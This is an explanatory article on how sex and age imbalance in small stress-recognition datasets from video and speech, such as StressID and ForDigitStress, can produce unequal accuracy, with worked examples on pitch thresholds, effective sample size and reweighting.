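# Sex and age imbalance in small datasets for recognising stress from video and speech, and how to test for unequal accuracy

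## Stress recognition from video and speech, and what demographic imbalance means

Stress recognition means predicting from recordings whether, or how strongly, a person is stressed. It is part of affective computing, the branch of computer science that studies how to measure, interpret and respond to human emotions and related states. Some systems measure heart rate or sweat with sensors on the body. Video and speech need only a camera and a microphone, which most people already carry, and insurers and software companies have begun to offer stress checks that use them.

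The recordings used for stress recognition systems come from a small number of people, often students and often mostly of one sex. This kind of skew is called demographic imbalance. It can make a system less accurate for under-represented groups, though a test on a few dozen participants may be too small to show the difference. Both problems start with how researchers make and label the recordings.

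### From a stressful task to a score

The Trier Social Stress Test is a standard laboratory procedure for inducing stress. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) describes it as a mock job interview that creates social-evaluative threat, meaning the prospect that other people will judge you badly. In the version used in *Smelling the romantic partner's natural body odor*, participants get ten minutes to prepare a speech, then enter another room where a man and a woman in white lab coats sit with trained neutral faces and a camera stands in plain view. They speak for five minutes and do difficult arithmetic for five more. In *Binary symbolic dynamics analysis to detect stress-associated changes*, participants did the arithmetic by repeatedly subtracting 13, starting from 1,022.

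Researchers who want recordings of faces and voices often adapt this procedure. Heimerl, Prajod and colleagues (2024), in *The ForDigitStress Dataset*, moved the interview online. Their 40 participants sent in their CVs, and an interviewer in a separate room asked them critical questions over a laptop. Chaptoukaev, Strizhkova and colleagues, in *StressID*, had 65 participants do eleven short tasks. These included describing their strengths and weaknesses as if to an employer, counting backwards from 1,011 in sevens, and some restful activities.

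Each stretch of recording then needs a label, stressed or not stressed, and research groups assign it in different ways. The StressID participants rated their own stress from 0 to 10 after each task, and a rating of 5 or more counted as stressed. In ForDigitStress, two psychologists labelled the videos frame by frame, using what they saw and what the participants reported afterwards. Other groups label by task, so every minute of an interview counts as stressed for every participant. These methods can produce different labels for the same recording. *Coping with Stress in Athletes* cites a review in which only about a quarter of Trier test studies found a significant correlation between reported stress and cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress.

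Next, software turns the recording into numbers called features. For the face, Chaptoukaev and colleagues sampled five frames a second and measured the direction of gaze and 18 facial action units (coded movements of particular muscles, such as raising the cheeks). They reduced each video to 84 numbers by taking the average and spread of each measurement over the task. For the voice, the best-known feature is pitch, or fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Spectral features describe how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech* (Schewski, Magimai Doss and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies of stress, negative emotion and mental load, and found that stress tended to go with higher pitch, greater intensity and shorter speech.

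That pattern is less dependable outside the laboratory. Topalian, Elbeji and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Signatures of Momentary Psychological Stress in Real-Life Environments*, analysed voice recordings that 4,155 people had made at home. They found no vocal feature that tracked reported stress across women and men, French and English, and both of the vocal tasks they set. Among English-speaking men who held a long "aah", pitch was lower in those who reported more stress. (They compared different people at one moment, whereas most laboratory studies compare the same person before and during a stressor, so the two results can both be right.)

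Researchers can also replace hand-designed features with an embedding, a list of numbers that a large pretrained speech model computes from the raw sound. Such a model learns from unlabelled speech by predicting missing parts of the recording, as *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) explains for one widely used model, wav2vec 2.0. Embeddings are attractive in a small field because these models train on far more audio than its labelled datasets contain. *DIVINE* (2026) puts the training data of a similar model, WavLM, at 94,000 hours, while StressID contains about 6 hours of labelled audio.

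The last component is a classifier, which learns to map features to labels. One of the simplest, k-nearest neighbours, gives a new clip the most common label among the training clips most similar to it. A classifier should be judged by its accuracy on people who were not in its training data. Heimerl and colleagues trained on all participants but one, tested on that one, repeated this for each participant, and reached 91.7% accuracy with face, voice, posture, heart and skin signals combined. In *MUPA²S*, Gkikas, Kassiotis and colleagues (2026) reached 69.4% from facial video alone, testing on 12 people they had kept out of training. The StressID baselines also reached about 69% with facial features, but the data were split randomly by task, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

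All of these scores partly reflect something other than stress. Gkikas and colleagues point out that several of their stressful tasks made people talk while the video tasks did not, so their model may partly have learned to detect mouth movement.

### Why the datasets stay small

The Trier session in *Binary symbolic dynamics analysis to detect stress-associated changes* took 30 minutes of waiting, 20 minutes of test and 60 minutes of recovery. Testing 50 participants this way would take more than 90 hours of laboratory time, and the test needs a two-person panel. Good labels take further work. Heimerl and colleagues took six saliva samples from each participant to check that cortisol had risen, and their two psychologists labelled over 21 hours of material, watching the videos several times. In *Voice as objective biomarker of stress*, Menne, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) argue for using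 the voice instead of cortisol sampling, partly because they consider sampling intrusive and time-consuming.

Consent is a separate obstacle, because anonymising a video of a face makes the expression unusable. Chaptoukaev and colleagues let participants choose whether to release their video to other researchers, and 62 of the 65 agreed. Two of the three who declined were among the study's only 18 women, so the proportion of men is slightly higher in the released videos than in the full sample. Many research groups release nothing. Ometov, Mezina and colleagues (2025), in *Stress and Emotion Open Access Data*, started with 34 datasets on stress, emotion and related conditions, most of them from wearable sensors, and ended with nine that were fully open.

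When each participant requires this many resources, researchers tend to take whoever volunteers, and the volunteers near a university laboratory are mostly students and staff. Chaptoukaev and colleagues say they set no conditions on gender, race, age or education because they preferred a larger sample.

### Three kinds of imbalance

Sex is a biological category and gender a social one, and both could affect stress recognition. The size of the larynx affects pitch, while habits of smiling or of admitting to stress are at least partly social. Most datasets cannot separate the two because they record one answer per person, usually binary. StressID lists "sex" among the personal details collected and then discusses a "gender imbalance". ForDigitStress reports female, male and diverse participants, with one person in the last category. It is safest to use each study's own term without inferring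 more from it.

Imbalance itself comes in three kinds. This invented dataset has all of them:

| | Participants | Clips | Stressed clips | Unstressed clips | Share stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 400 | 260 | 140 | 65% |
| Women | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| All | 50 | 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% |

The groups are imbalanced, since four in five participants are men. The labels are also imbalanced, since 70% of all clips are labelled "stressed" (bottom row). Imbalance of labels within groups is easier to miss. The base rate, the share of a group's clips labelled "stressed", is 90% for women and 65% for men. A useless rule that calls every clip stressed would therefore be right on 90% of the women's clips and 65% of the men's. Real data can also have this imbalance. In the home recordings of Topalian and colleagues, women reported more stress than men in both languages.

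Fixing one kind of imbalance does not fix the others. If the study recruits 30 more women who respond just like the first ten, the groups are equal at 40 each, but the base rates are still 90% and 65%. The imbalance between labels also gets worse, with 620 of 800 clips (77.5%) now labelled as stressed.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give these distinctions a formal basis. They call the three kinds attribute imbalance, class imbalance and spurious correlation, and they write the probability of a label y, given an input x, as a product:

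P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

Here x_core stands for the features that belong to the label (the signs of stress), and a for attributes such as sex or age. The first factor is the evidence from those signs. The last is how common the label is, so it reflects any imbalance between labels. The middle factor measures how strongly the attribute and the label are associated. If sex is unrelated to stress in the training data, this factor equals 1 and has no effect. In the invented dataset, ignoring the core features, women supply 90 of the 350 stressed clips and 100 of all 500 clips, so the factor is (90/350) ÷ (100/500), or about 1.29. For men it is about 0.93. A classifier that can tell a woman's voice from a man's can use that difference to score better on these clips, but it will make mistakes where the difference does not hold.

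Yang and colleagues add a further case, which they call attribute generalisation, where a group is missing from the training data altogether. This is common for age; for example, nobody in ForDigitStress was older than 31.

### Participants and clips

The table counts both participants and clips, which are easy to confuse. A clip is one recording, and each participant usually supplies several. The 58 participants in *MUPA²S* gave 629 recordings, and the 12 in the test set gave 132. Many groups cut recordings up further. Gkikas, Kassiotis and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, describe earlier studies that used 15-second or 2-second pieces. The 132 two-minute test recordings would yield 7,920 two-second pieces from the same 12 people.

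Clips from one person resemble each other because they share the same face, voice, lighting and microphone. The usual features do not remove this similarity. *Combining Facial Videos and Biosignals for Stress Estimation During Driving* (2026) notes that common facial representations mix identity and pose with expression. Errors therefore cluster by person. If one woman's resting face has a lowered brow that a model treats as tension, the model will probably be wrong on most of her unstressed clips, and each further clip of her adds little information beyond the first.

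Statisticians put a number on this with the effective sample size. For N clips with m clips per person it is

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two clips of the same person, in this case between the model being right on one and being right on the other. Take 500 clips from 50 people, ten each. If ρ is 0, the clips really are worth 500 independent observations. If ρ is 1, they are worth 50. At 0.5, a value picked only for illustration, they are worth about 91, and the 100 clips from the ten women in the table are worth about 18.

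The smallest cell in that table provides even weaker evidence. Its ten unstressed clips might come from ten women or from only one, and a table that counted only clips would not show which.

### Clinical-adjacent use

This matters more because stress recognition is already on sale for clinical-adjacent use, meaning wellbeing, screening or monitoring that can influence health decisions without being a diagnosis. Speechmatics and its partner thymia offer more than 30 health signals, including stress, from a short stretch of speech (*AI can now understand health signals from 15 seconds of your voice*, 2026). The American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (2026) described voice analysis as not yet ready for use in practice, though it covers depression and other mental illnesses rather than stress as such.

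The insurer Cigna put a voice test online that gives a stress score from about a minute of speech, and described it as "clinical-grade". In an independent check, *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress* (Yawer, Liss and Berisha, 2023), 60 people took the test twice within one session of at most ten minutes. The agreement between their first and second scores was −0.106, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The scores also did not correlate significantly with an established stress questionnaire. The study did not compare groups, and a comparison would have been of little use because the scores were so inconsistent.

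Yawer and colleagues list false reassurance, increased anxiety and inappropriate treatment among the possible results of a wrong score. For example, a 58-year-old nurse who has slept badly for months might take a voice test on her insurer's website, get a result of "low" stress, and cancel her doctor's appointment. An employer's wellbeing app might flag a calm 24-year-old man as highly stressed three weeks in a row because he talks fast and at a high pitch. He might then start to worry about his health and ask for medication he does not need.

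The nurse's case is a false negative, which lowers sensitivity, the share of stressed cases that a system detects. The young man's case is a false positive. Either error can occur mostly in one group without this showing in the overall accuracy. On the invented dataset above, a model that is right on 85% of the men's clips and only half of the women's has an overall accuracy of 78%.

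## Who is recorded in stress and emotion datasets

To find a difference in accuracy between women and men, researchers need recordings of enough women and a file that lists each participant's sex. Many stress datasets lack one or the other.

The table below lists twelve of them. Eleven contain video or speech. WESAD contains only signals from body sensors, but the table includes it because so many studies reuse it. Shelke, Sneh and colleagues (2025) describe SAVSD and AVD in *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection*. For SAVSD, they filmed students with a cheap smartphone on a tripod while each gave a two-minute speech on a random topic. AVD is similar, but its speeches are slightly longer. MUPA²S is the 58-person dataset that Gkikas and colleagues collected. The figures for Ulm-TSST, BESST, VERBIO, SWELL-KW and WorkStress3D come from Chatzaki and Tsiknakis (2025),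 in *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals*, and those for UBFC-Phys from Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi (2025), in *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*.

| Dataset | Participants | Women / men | Age in years | Signals | Source of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StressID | 65 | 18 / 47 | 29 ± 7 | Face video, voice, heart, skin, breathing | Self-rating after each task |
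| ForDigitStress | 40 | Women, men and one diverse participant | 31 at most | Video, voice, pulse, skin | Two psychologists, using self-reports |
| SAVSD | 128 | 34 / 94 | 19.5 ± 1.5 | Face video, voice | Questionnaire after the speech |
| AVD | 101 | 35 / 66 | 21.1 ± 3.3 | Face video, voice | Two questions after the speech |
| MUPA²S | 58 | 34 / 24 | 26.9 ± 4.8 | Face video, heart | Assigned task |
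| Ulm-TSST | 69 | 49 / 20 | 18–39 | Video, voice, text, heart, skin, breathing | Outside raters, who scored emotion |
| UBFC-Phys | 56 | 46 / 10 | 19–38 | Face video, pulse, skin | Task, with anxiety scores before and after |
| BESST | 90 | 21 / 69 | 19–26 | Face video, voice, heart, skin | Assigned task |
| VERBIO | 55 | 23 / 32 | Mean 22 | Voice, heart, skin | Anxiety questionnaires |
| SWELL-KW | 25 | 8 / 17 | Mean 25 | Face video, posture, heart, skin | Questionnaires after office tasks |
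| WorkStress3D | 20 | 7 / 13 | Mean 38 | Face video, voice, pulse, skin | Short surveys during the day |
| WESAD | 15 | 3 / 12 | 27.5 ± 2.4 | Body sensors only | Task, with questionnaires |

The share of women runs from 20% in WESAD to 82% in UBFC-Phys. Among the ten video or speech datasets with exact counts, seven have more men and three have more women. The ages vary much less. Only WorkStress3D has a mean above 30, and it has 20 participants. (Not every figure is firm: Shelke and colleagues put BESST at 79 participants rather than 90.)

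### Sex skew runs both ways

Several research groups have counted women and men across larger collections of datasets. The audit closest to video and speech is *Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023), which concerns emotion rather than stress. Starting from a recent review of the field, it examined 26 laboratory datasets with 1,121 people. Twenty-two of the 26 capture faces, voices or body movement, and only WESAD is about stress. Most had roughly equal numbers of women and men. Among the exceptions were two sets of facial expressions, JAFFE, with ten women and no men, and Oulu-CASIA, with 21 women among 80 people.

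The 25 datasets that report the number of women include 1,086 people in total, of whom 545, almost exactly half, are women. A model trained only on Oulu-CASIA does not benefit from this overall balance.

Chatzaki and Tsiknakis found less balance in the 32 open datasets they judged suitable for stress research. Twelve had mostly men, seven had mostly women, nine were close to equal, and four gave no split. About a third of the 32 include video or speech, and the rest contain mainly brain, heart and skin signals. A single reviewer selected the studies, and some entries do not add up. For example, the review lists 17 women and 13 men among the 27 participants of MAHNOB-HCI, whereas Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga's percentage implies 16 women and 11 men. The counts are probably good enough to show the overall pattern, but anyone planning to use a dataset should check its own paper.

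In a larger review of wearables, *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues (2026) examined 134 studies of stress in college students from 2020 to 2025. They report that most of the studies that gave a sex distribution had more men than women. However, 67 of the 134 used WESAD, so the same 12 men and three women account for about half of the splits in the review. Among the roughly 45 studies in its main table that give some other split, a majority of women is about as common as a majority of men. The apparent shortage of women in wearable research therefore comes largely from the repeated use of one small dataset.

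A camera can estimate a person's pulse from slight changes in skin colour as blood moves through the face, and some video-based stress systems use this signal. Bondarenko and colleagues audited the public datasets behind 100 studies of this way of measuring pulse. Of the 18 datasets in their table with a known split between men and women, 14 have more men, three have more women, and one is equal. The imbalance towards men is clearer here than in the emotion datasets. All three datasets with more women, including UBFC-Phys, recorded people during stressful or emotional tasks, while many of the others were built to test cameras, lighting or movement.

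### Age skew runs towards the young

The papers in Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga's audit that reported a mean age all put it between 20 and 30, except one that reported 33. Few participants were over 50. The 4DFAB dataset had the widest age range, from 5 to 75, but its older group made up only 5.5% of its 180 participants, or about ten people.

Chatzaki and Tsiknakis found that most of the stress-related datasets had participants between 18 and 30, and that only three had a mean age or an age range above 30. Going by their table, these are a study of hospital nurses, a laboratory study called MMSD, and WorkStress3D. The first two used only body sensors, so of the three, only WorkStress3D could be used to study older faces or voices.

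Some of the camera-based pulse datasets cover a wider age range. OBF, for instance, has 100 participants aged 18 to 68, but that range doesn't show how many were older, since one 68-year-old is enough to produce it. The review of college students cannot add anything about age, because Sathyanarayana and colleagues looked for studies of people aged 18 to 24.

The 58-year-old nurse in the earlier example would be older than almost everyone in the table of stress datasets. Chatzaki and Tsiknakis note that biomedical research on stress also neglects people aged 35 to 65, concentrating on those younger or older. Menopause and a gradual decline in testosterone occur during those years, and both affect the hormones involved in the stress response. People in this age range are also a large part of the market for a wellbeing product aimed at employees.

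### How the skew arises

Recruitment on campus probably explains most of the age pattern, as Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga also think. Chaptoukaev and colleagues recruited for StressID mainly by email and word of mouth. Word of mouth tends to reach people who resemble those already taking part. Master's students made up 32% of their participants and PhD students 20%, and the other 48% worked in what they call tertiary professions. Even with this many non-students, the mean age was only 29.

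Campus recruitment could also explain why some datasets have more women and others more men. In many countries, psychology students are mostly women and engineering students are mostly men, so the sex balance may depend on which department runs the study. This would fit the difference between the emotion and camera-testing datasets above, but none of the audits tested this explanation.

Recruitment can also counter the skew. Ometov and colleagues report that researchers deliberately recruited more people from under-represented groups for GLOBEM, which followed 497 people at a university through their phones and fitness trackers. GLOBEM contains no video or speech.

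The choice of stressor also determines who can sensibly take part. Heimerl and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, MuSE, which used final exams as the stressor, and all 28 participants were college students. The hospital study had 15 participants, all women. The mock job interview used in ForDigitStress suits people who expect to look for work, but it might not stress somebody who retired ten years ago in the same way. Chatzaki and Tsiknakis cite a call for a version of the Trier test validated for different ages.

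Safety rules and exclusion criteria can also affect who is recorded. The WESAD study excluded pregnant women and heavy smokers. Chaptoukaev and colleagues excluded anyone with a pacemaker or other implanted electronic device because participants wore sensors on the body. Pacemakers are much more common in old age, so this rule probably makes older participants harder to find. The rule makes sense for heart and skin recordings, but a study that used only a camera and microphone would not need it.

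The imbalance carries over when other researchers reuse the data. Sathyanarayana and colleagues found that 84 of the 134 studies they examined relied on existing datasets, and only four of the 134 justified their sample size. WESAD includes only three women, so 67 papers can use it without adding data from any others.

### From 65 participants to 13 women

More participants can drop out between the recording session and the analysis. StressID, for example, reports these losses in unusual detail.

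Three participants declined to release their video, and a camera malfunction damaged the recordings of nine people, including one of those three. This removes 11 people and leaves 54 with video. The number with sound is less certain. Chaptoukaev and colleagues report 55, while the dataset's website, run by the French research institute Inria, lists 56.

Shelke and colleagues later used StressID to test a model that needs both picture and sound. They used only the speaking task and had 53 participants, probably those with both kinds of recording. Chaptoukaev and colleagues count 370 tasks with every signal available, which is close to the 371 that 53 people would give if each did seven spoken tasks.

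| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 18 | 47 | 28% |
| Speaking task, video and sound | 13 | 40 | 25% |
| Lost | 5 | 7 | |

The smaller sample is missing five of the 18 women (28%) and seven of the 47 men (15%). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance, and there is no reason to think the camera failed more often for women. But losing five people, even by chance, matters more in a group of 18 than in a group of 47, because only 13 remain.

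Selecting a single task reduces the data further. Each participant did up to 11 tasks on video, so 13 women could supply as many as 143 clips, but the speaking task supplies just 13, one for each woman. Only four of these clips are labelled "not stressed", so any estimate of how often a model wrongly classifies women as stressed depends on four people.

### When sex and age are missing from the record

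Published papers do not always report their participants' sex or age. In the college-student review, 37 of the 134 studies (27.6%) did not report a sex distribution. Bondarenko and colleagues' table of camera-based pulse datasets has no sex split for seven of 25, about the same share. Ometov and colleagues list nine fully open datasets, mainly from wearables and phones, and give no gender for four and no age for four. Reporting was better in the emotion datasets that Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga examined, where only one of the 26 papers omitted sex, though seven omitted age.

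Some reviews omit sex breakdowns that are available elsewhere. Ometov and colleagues list the numbers of women and men in WESAD as unspecified, though other reviews give them. Bondarenko and colleagues give no sex breakdown for MAHNOB-HCI, which Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga list as 59% female. When a review lacks a figure, the original paper is worth checking before ruling out the dataset.

To test whether a model is less accurate for women, a user needs to know which StressID recordings are of women, not only that the dataset has 18 of them. The supplement to the StressID paper is unclear about whether users get this information. Chaptoukaev and colleagues write there that participants' sex, age and background are "not published", but on the same page they write that additional demographic information comes with the dataset and that users should take it into account. They describe the download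 as containing the recordings and three label files, which hold self-ratings and stress labels, and they mention no file with each participant's sex or age. The additional information may therefore consist of totals for the whole sample.

Shelke and colleagues nevertheless report how many women and men in their StressID subset were stressed, without explaining where they got the participants' sex. They may have asked the StressID team or watched the videos. Watching the videos is less reliable than using a record, because it gives only the viewer's impression of a person's gender, which may differ from the participant's own answer. It is much worse for age, since few people can reliably tell a 34-year-old from a 41-year-old, and it is impossible for the 11 people without video. Chaptoukaev and colleagues also ask users not to augment the data in ways that further expose participants' identities,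 and adding sex and age labels might come close to doing that.

According to Inria, only someone with a permanent academic position can sign the StressID licence, so a company wanting to check its stress product on the dataset, or a regulator wanting to check the company, would need a partner with such a position. Anyone planning a comparison by sex or age should first ask the StressID team for participant-level records, and should assume until then that the standard download does not allow the comparison.

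UBFC-Phys and SAVSD do release participants' gender, so both allow a comparison by gender. The French laboratory ImViA (2020) modelled the three stages of UBFC-Phys on the Trier test and provides a text file for each participant. According to *UBFC-Phys* (Meziati Sabour, 2021), the file gives the person's gender, the date, and whether they did the stressful version of the experiment or a control version. But UBFC-Phys has only ten men, and some of them may have been in the control version. SAVSD has 34 women, but its participants' ages have a mean of 19.5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5, so it is useless for comparing age groups.

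Privacy is a reasonable argument for withholding each participant's age and sex, and it is strongest for those who refused to release their video. In a group of 65 people recruited largely by word of mouth, a colleague might recognise the only woman in her fifties from those two details. The argument is weak for the 54 people whose faces are in the release, because a video identifies a person far better than their sex and a ten-year age band would.

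## How a skewed training sample produces unequal accuracy

Training adjusts a classifier until its average loss on the training clips is as low as possible. The loss is a number for how wrong the classifier is on one clip. Since every clip comes from someone in one group or another, the average splits into a weighted sum:

average loss = (women's share of clips × women's average loss) + (men's share × men's average loss)

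*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) uses the same decomposition for any number of groups. In StressID, if everyone supplies the same number of clips, women supply 18/65 of them, or 28%, and men supply 72%. A change to the model that lowers men's average loss by 0.01 therefore lowers the overall loss unless it raises women's average loss by more than 0.026. The training procedure has no rule about sex, so this trade-off arises only because there are more men in the data.

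### When the weights matter

The weights matter only if no single model minimises the loss for both women and men, because a model that did would also minimise the weighted sum, whatever the weights were.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested how a group's share of the training data affects accuracy on that group. They fine-tuned models on image and text datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. One model classified digits as odd or even. The share of red and green digits made almost no difference to accuracy on either colour, because colour has nothing to do with whether a number is odd. But accuracy on digits above five fell sharply as their share fell, and the same happened with digits below five, because a model has to recognise a digit to classify it as odd or even.

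Leaving a group out of the fine-tuning data also had mixed effects in medical imaging. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

Alloula and colleagues explain the difference by how far apart the groups lie in the numbers that a pretrained model computes, comparing only cases with the same label. They measure this separation, ε, on a scale from 0 (the groups look identical) to 1 (they do not overlap). If only the model's last layer is trainable, they prove that changing the mix of groups can change one group's accuracy by at most

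2ε + the change in overall accuracy

A stress classifier built on a fixed speech embedding has this design. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, recruiting more women could change the accuracy for women by at most four percentage points. If ε is 0.5 or above, the limit is at least 100 points, so any change is possible. For linear classifiers, *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) gives each group's accuracy as a continuous function of the training mix, so a gap is unlikely to vanish suddenly at a particular share of women.

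### Why a small group is also a noisy one

Counting each woman in StressID 2.6 times as heavily as each man gives the two groups equal weight, but the women's average loss still comes from 18 people. If loss varies as much among women as among men, the typical chance error in the women's average is about 1.6 times that in the average over the 47 men. Each woman makes up 2.8% of the total weight and each man 1.1%, so one woman with an unusual resting face can affect the model more than any one man. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 65 participants provide about as much information as 52 equally weighted ones.

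Rolf and colleagues make the general point that this kind of weighting is right on average but can be highly variable when a group is severely under-represented. (Whether it helps in practice is a separate question.) They also propose a scaling law for the loss on group g:

loss ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from everyone. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data, and σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. The first term shrinks only with more data from the group, while the second shrinks with more data from anyone. The last term, δ, remains however much data of the same kind researchers add, and it may be higher for a group whose stress labels are less reliable. If σ is zero for women, their share of the training data makes no difference, as with the red and green digits. If σ is large,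 data from 47 men is a poor substitute for data from more women. The law applies only above some minimum group size, and 18 people could well be below it.

How much a skewed training sample affects the accuracy of stress recognition depends on whether stress looks and sounds the same in women and men, and in 25-year-olds and 60-year-olds.

### What differs in the voice

Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans*, recorded 12,901 Icelanders aged 18 to 93 and found that men's average pitch was about five standard deviations below women's. Women's pitch fell by 0.8 Hz a year until about 60 and then stayed level, whereas men's stayed level until about 60 and then rose. *Vocal Age Disguise*, which studied only 18 women and 18 men, found instead that men's pitch peaked in their early forties.

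| Age | Women's pitch (Hz) | Men's pitch (Hz) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 223 | 124 | Gisladottir and colleagues |
| 60 | 197 | 124 | Gisladottir and colleagues |
| 90 | About 197 | 137 | Gisladottir and colleagues |
| 20–25 | 200 | 113 | *Vocal Age Disguise* |
| 40–45 | 199 | 122 | *Vocal Age Disguise* |
| 60–65 | 191 | 114 | *Vocal Age Disguise* |

The review *Aging-related decline in the neuromotor control of speech production* describes a third pattern, in which men's pitch falls slightly until 50 and then rises, while women's holds steady or drifts down until menopause and then falls. The Icelandic figures deserve the most weight because the sample is so large, but they compare different people of different ages, so some of the change could be a difference between generations.

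Resonances, or formants, are the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify, and they distinguish one vowel from another. Gisladottir and colleagues found that how they change with age depends on sex and on the vowel, with more frequent and larger changes in women. The review of ageing notes that the vocal tract lengthens more in women than in men during adulthood. The other acoustic signs of an ageing voice are harder to identify because, according to *Presbylarynx Revisited*, they vary with sex, the speaking task, the recording conditions and the software.

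The effect of stress is small by comparison. Schewski and colleagues found a significant rise in average pitch in 15 of 19 studies, while studies of resonances split three to two on whether they change. de Lacerda Veiga, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker*, pooled ten studies and found a rise of 0.55 standard deviations. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished reduced it to 0.17, which is not clearly different from zero. The effect also depends on the kind of stress. *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress* reports a rise of about half a standard deviation during stressful arithmetic and no significant rise when people were left out of a game.

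It is unclear whether women and men respond differently. De Lacerda Veiga and colleagues describe the effect as stronger in women, where it was significant, than in men, where it was not. But the estimates were nearly the same, 0.71 for women and 0.68 for men, and the one for men came from only two small groups. The subgroups differed significantly mostly because the estimate for the mixed samples was only 0.14, and all four of those samples used scripted speech, which generally showed little effect.

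Menne and colleagues did find a difference when they recorded 82 people reading short sentences before and after holding a hand in cold or warm water. Men showed smaller changes than women in pitch and in two measures of how steady the voice is. So the evidence is good that women and men start from different pitches, but it conflicts on whether stress changes their pitch by different amounts.

### A worked example with pitch

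Suppose, for illustration, that stress raises everyone's pitch by 8%, from 120 to 130 Hz in men and from 210 to 227 Hz in women. Suppose also that each of the 65 StressID participants supplies one calm clip and one stressed clip, and that the classifier labels a clip as stressed if its pitch is above a single threshold.

| Cut | Errors on men (94 clips) | Errors on women (36 clips) | Overall accuracy |
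|---|---|---|---|
| 125 Hz | 0 | 18 | 86% |
| 170 Hz | 47 | 18 | 50% |
| 220 Hz | 47 | 0 | 64% |

Training would produce a cut of 125 Hz, which classifies every man correctly but always labels women as stressed, so their sensitivity and false positive rate are both 100%. If the sample had 47 women and 18 men, training would produce a cut of 220 Hz, which misses every stressed man. With equal numbers, the two cuts would be equally accurate overall, and either one would fail for one sex. Balancing the sample does not help here because no single cut on raw pitch works for both sexes.

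Dividing each person's pitch by their own calm pitch, which is called baseline normalisation, helps. Calm clips then have a ratio of 1.00 and stressed clips 1.08 for both women and men, so a threshold of 1.04 classifies all 130 clips correctly. Subtracting the calm pitch works less evenly because stress raises pitch by 17 Hz in women and 10 Hz in men, so a threshold of 12 Hz would miss every stressed man.

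Real voices vary much more than those in the example. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* reports a standard deviation of 28 Hz for men's pitch, nearly three times the example's 10 Hz rise. A threshold of 125 Hz would therefore misclassify many men too, and a personal baseline should help correct for differences within each sex as well as between the sexes.

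A calm baseline recording is hard to get because someone who downloads a stress app may already be stressed. If a nurse who has slept badly for months records her baseline on the first evening, a later test will compare one stressed recording with another and show no change.

The baseline also has to come from the same kind of speech as the recording being tested. In the same study of recording methods, men's average pitch was 123 Hz in recorded readings and 133 Hz in phone interviews, a rise of 8%, which is as large as the stress effect in the example. Women's average pitch fell from 189 Hz to 171 Hz. A system that compared a phone call with a baseline taken from a recorded reading could therefore find stress in calm men and miss it in stressed women.

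Normalisation cannot supply a missing signal. Menne and colleagues trained their classifiers on before-and-after differences and adjusted each feature for sex. Their best model classified participants into the cold-water and warm-water groups with an AUC of 0.55. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) They suggest that reading fixed sentences leaves little room for expression.

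### What differs in the face

Ageing reduces muscle tone, adds wrinkles and makes eyebrow movements smaller. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga say these changes make it harder for software to detect emotions such as surprise or anger. A stress classifier trained on people in their twenties might mistake a permanent crease between an older person's brows for a frown, or miss a real frown because the movement is slight. Beards and make-up also change what a camera records. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga cite work in which controlling for them brought accuracy for women and men closer together, but warn that equal numbers of women and men do not by themselves guarantee similar accuracy.

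Habits of expression also differ, mostly by modest amounts. *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* reports that women smiled and raised their inner brows more often, while men furrowed their brows more often. *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression* measured happy faces and found no difference in how much women and men raised their cheeks, but women pulled up the corners of the mouth more strongly, by 0.165 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would pull up the corners of her mouth more strongly than a randomly chosen man about 55% of the time.

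The evidence on negative expressions conflicts. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, women showed more positive expression than men while watching joyful clips, but the sexes did not differ significantly in negative expression or in how they rated their own feelings. These studies concern emotion rather than stress, and how people smile at a funny video may not reliably predict how they smile in front of an unfriendly interview panel.

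Public speaking is a closer parallel to a stress test. Ristorcelli, Casanova and Ochs (2026), in *How gender shapes public speaking in virtual reality*, had 55 people give talks to friendly or hostile virtual audiences. Gender had no significant effect on the speakers' emotional experience or the quality of their talks, but women and men differed in their nonverbal behaviour. If they also show stress differently, a model that learns how stressed men typically behave could miss equally stressed women. This risk is plausible, but the study did not train a stress classifier to test it.

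### Other routes to unequal accuracy

Researchers often keep only the features that best predict the label in their sample. If most of the sample is male, this favours features that work for men. Suppose one feature scores 0.5 for usefulness in men and 0 in women, and another scores 0.3 in both. With StressID's proportions of men and women, the first feature averages 0.36 and ranks above the second, but in a balanced sample it would average 0.25 and rank below it.

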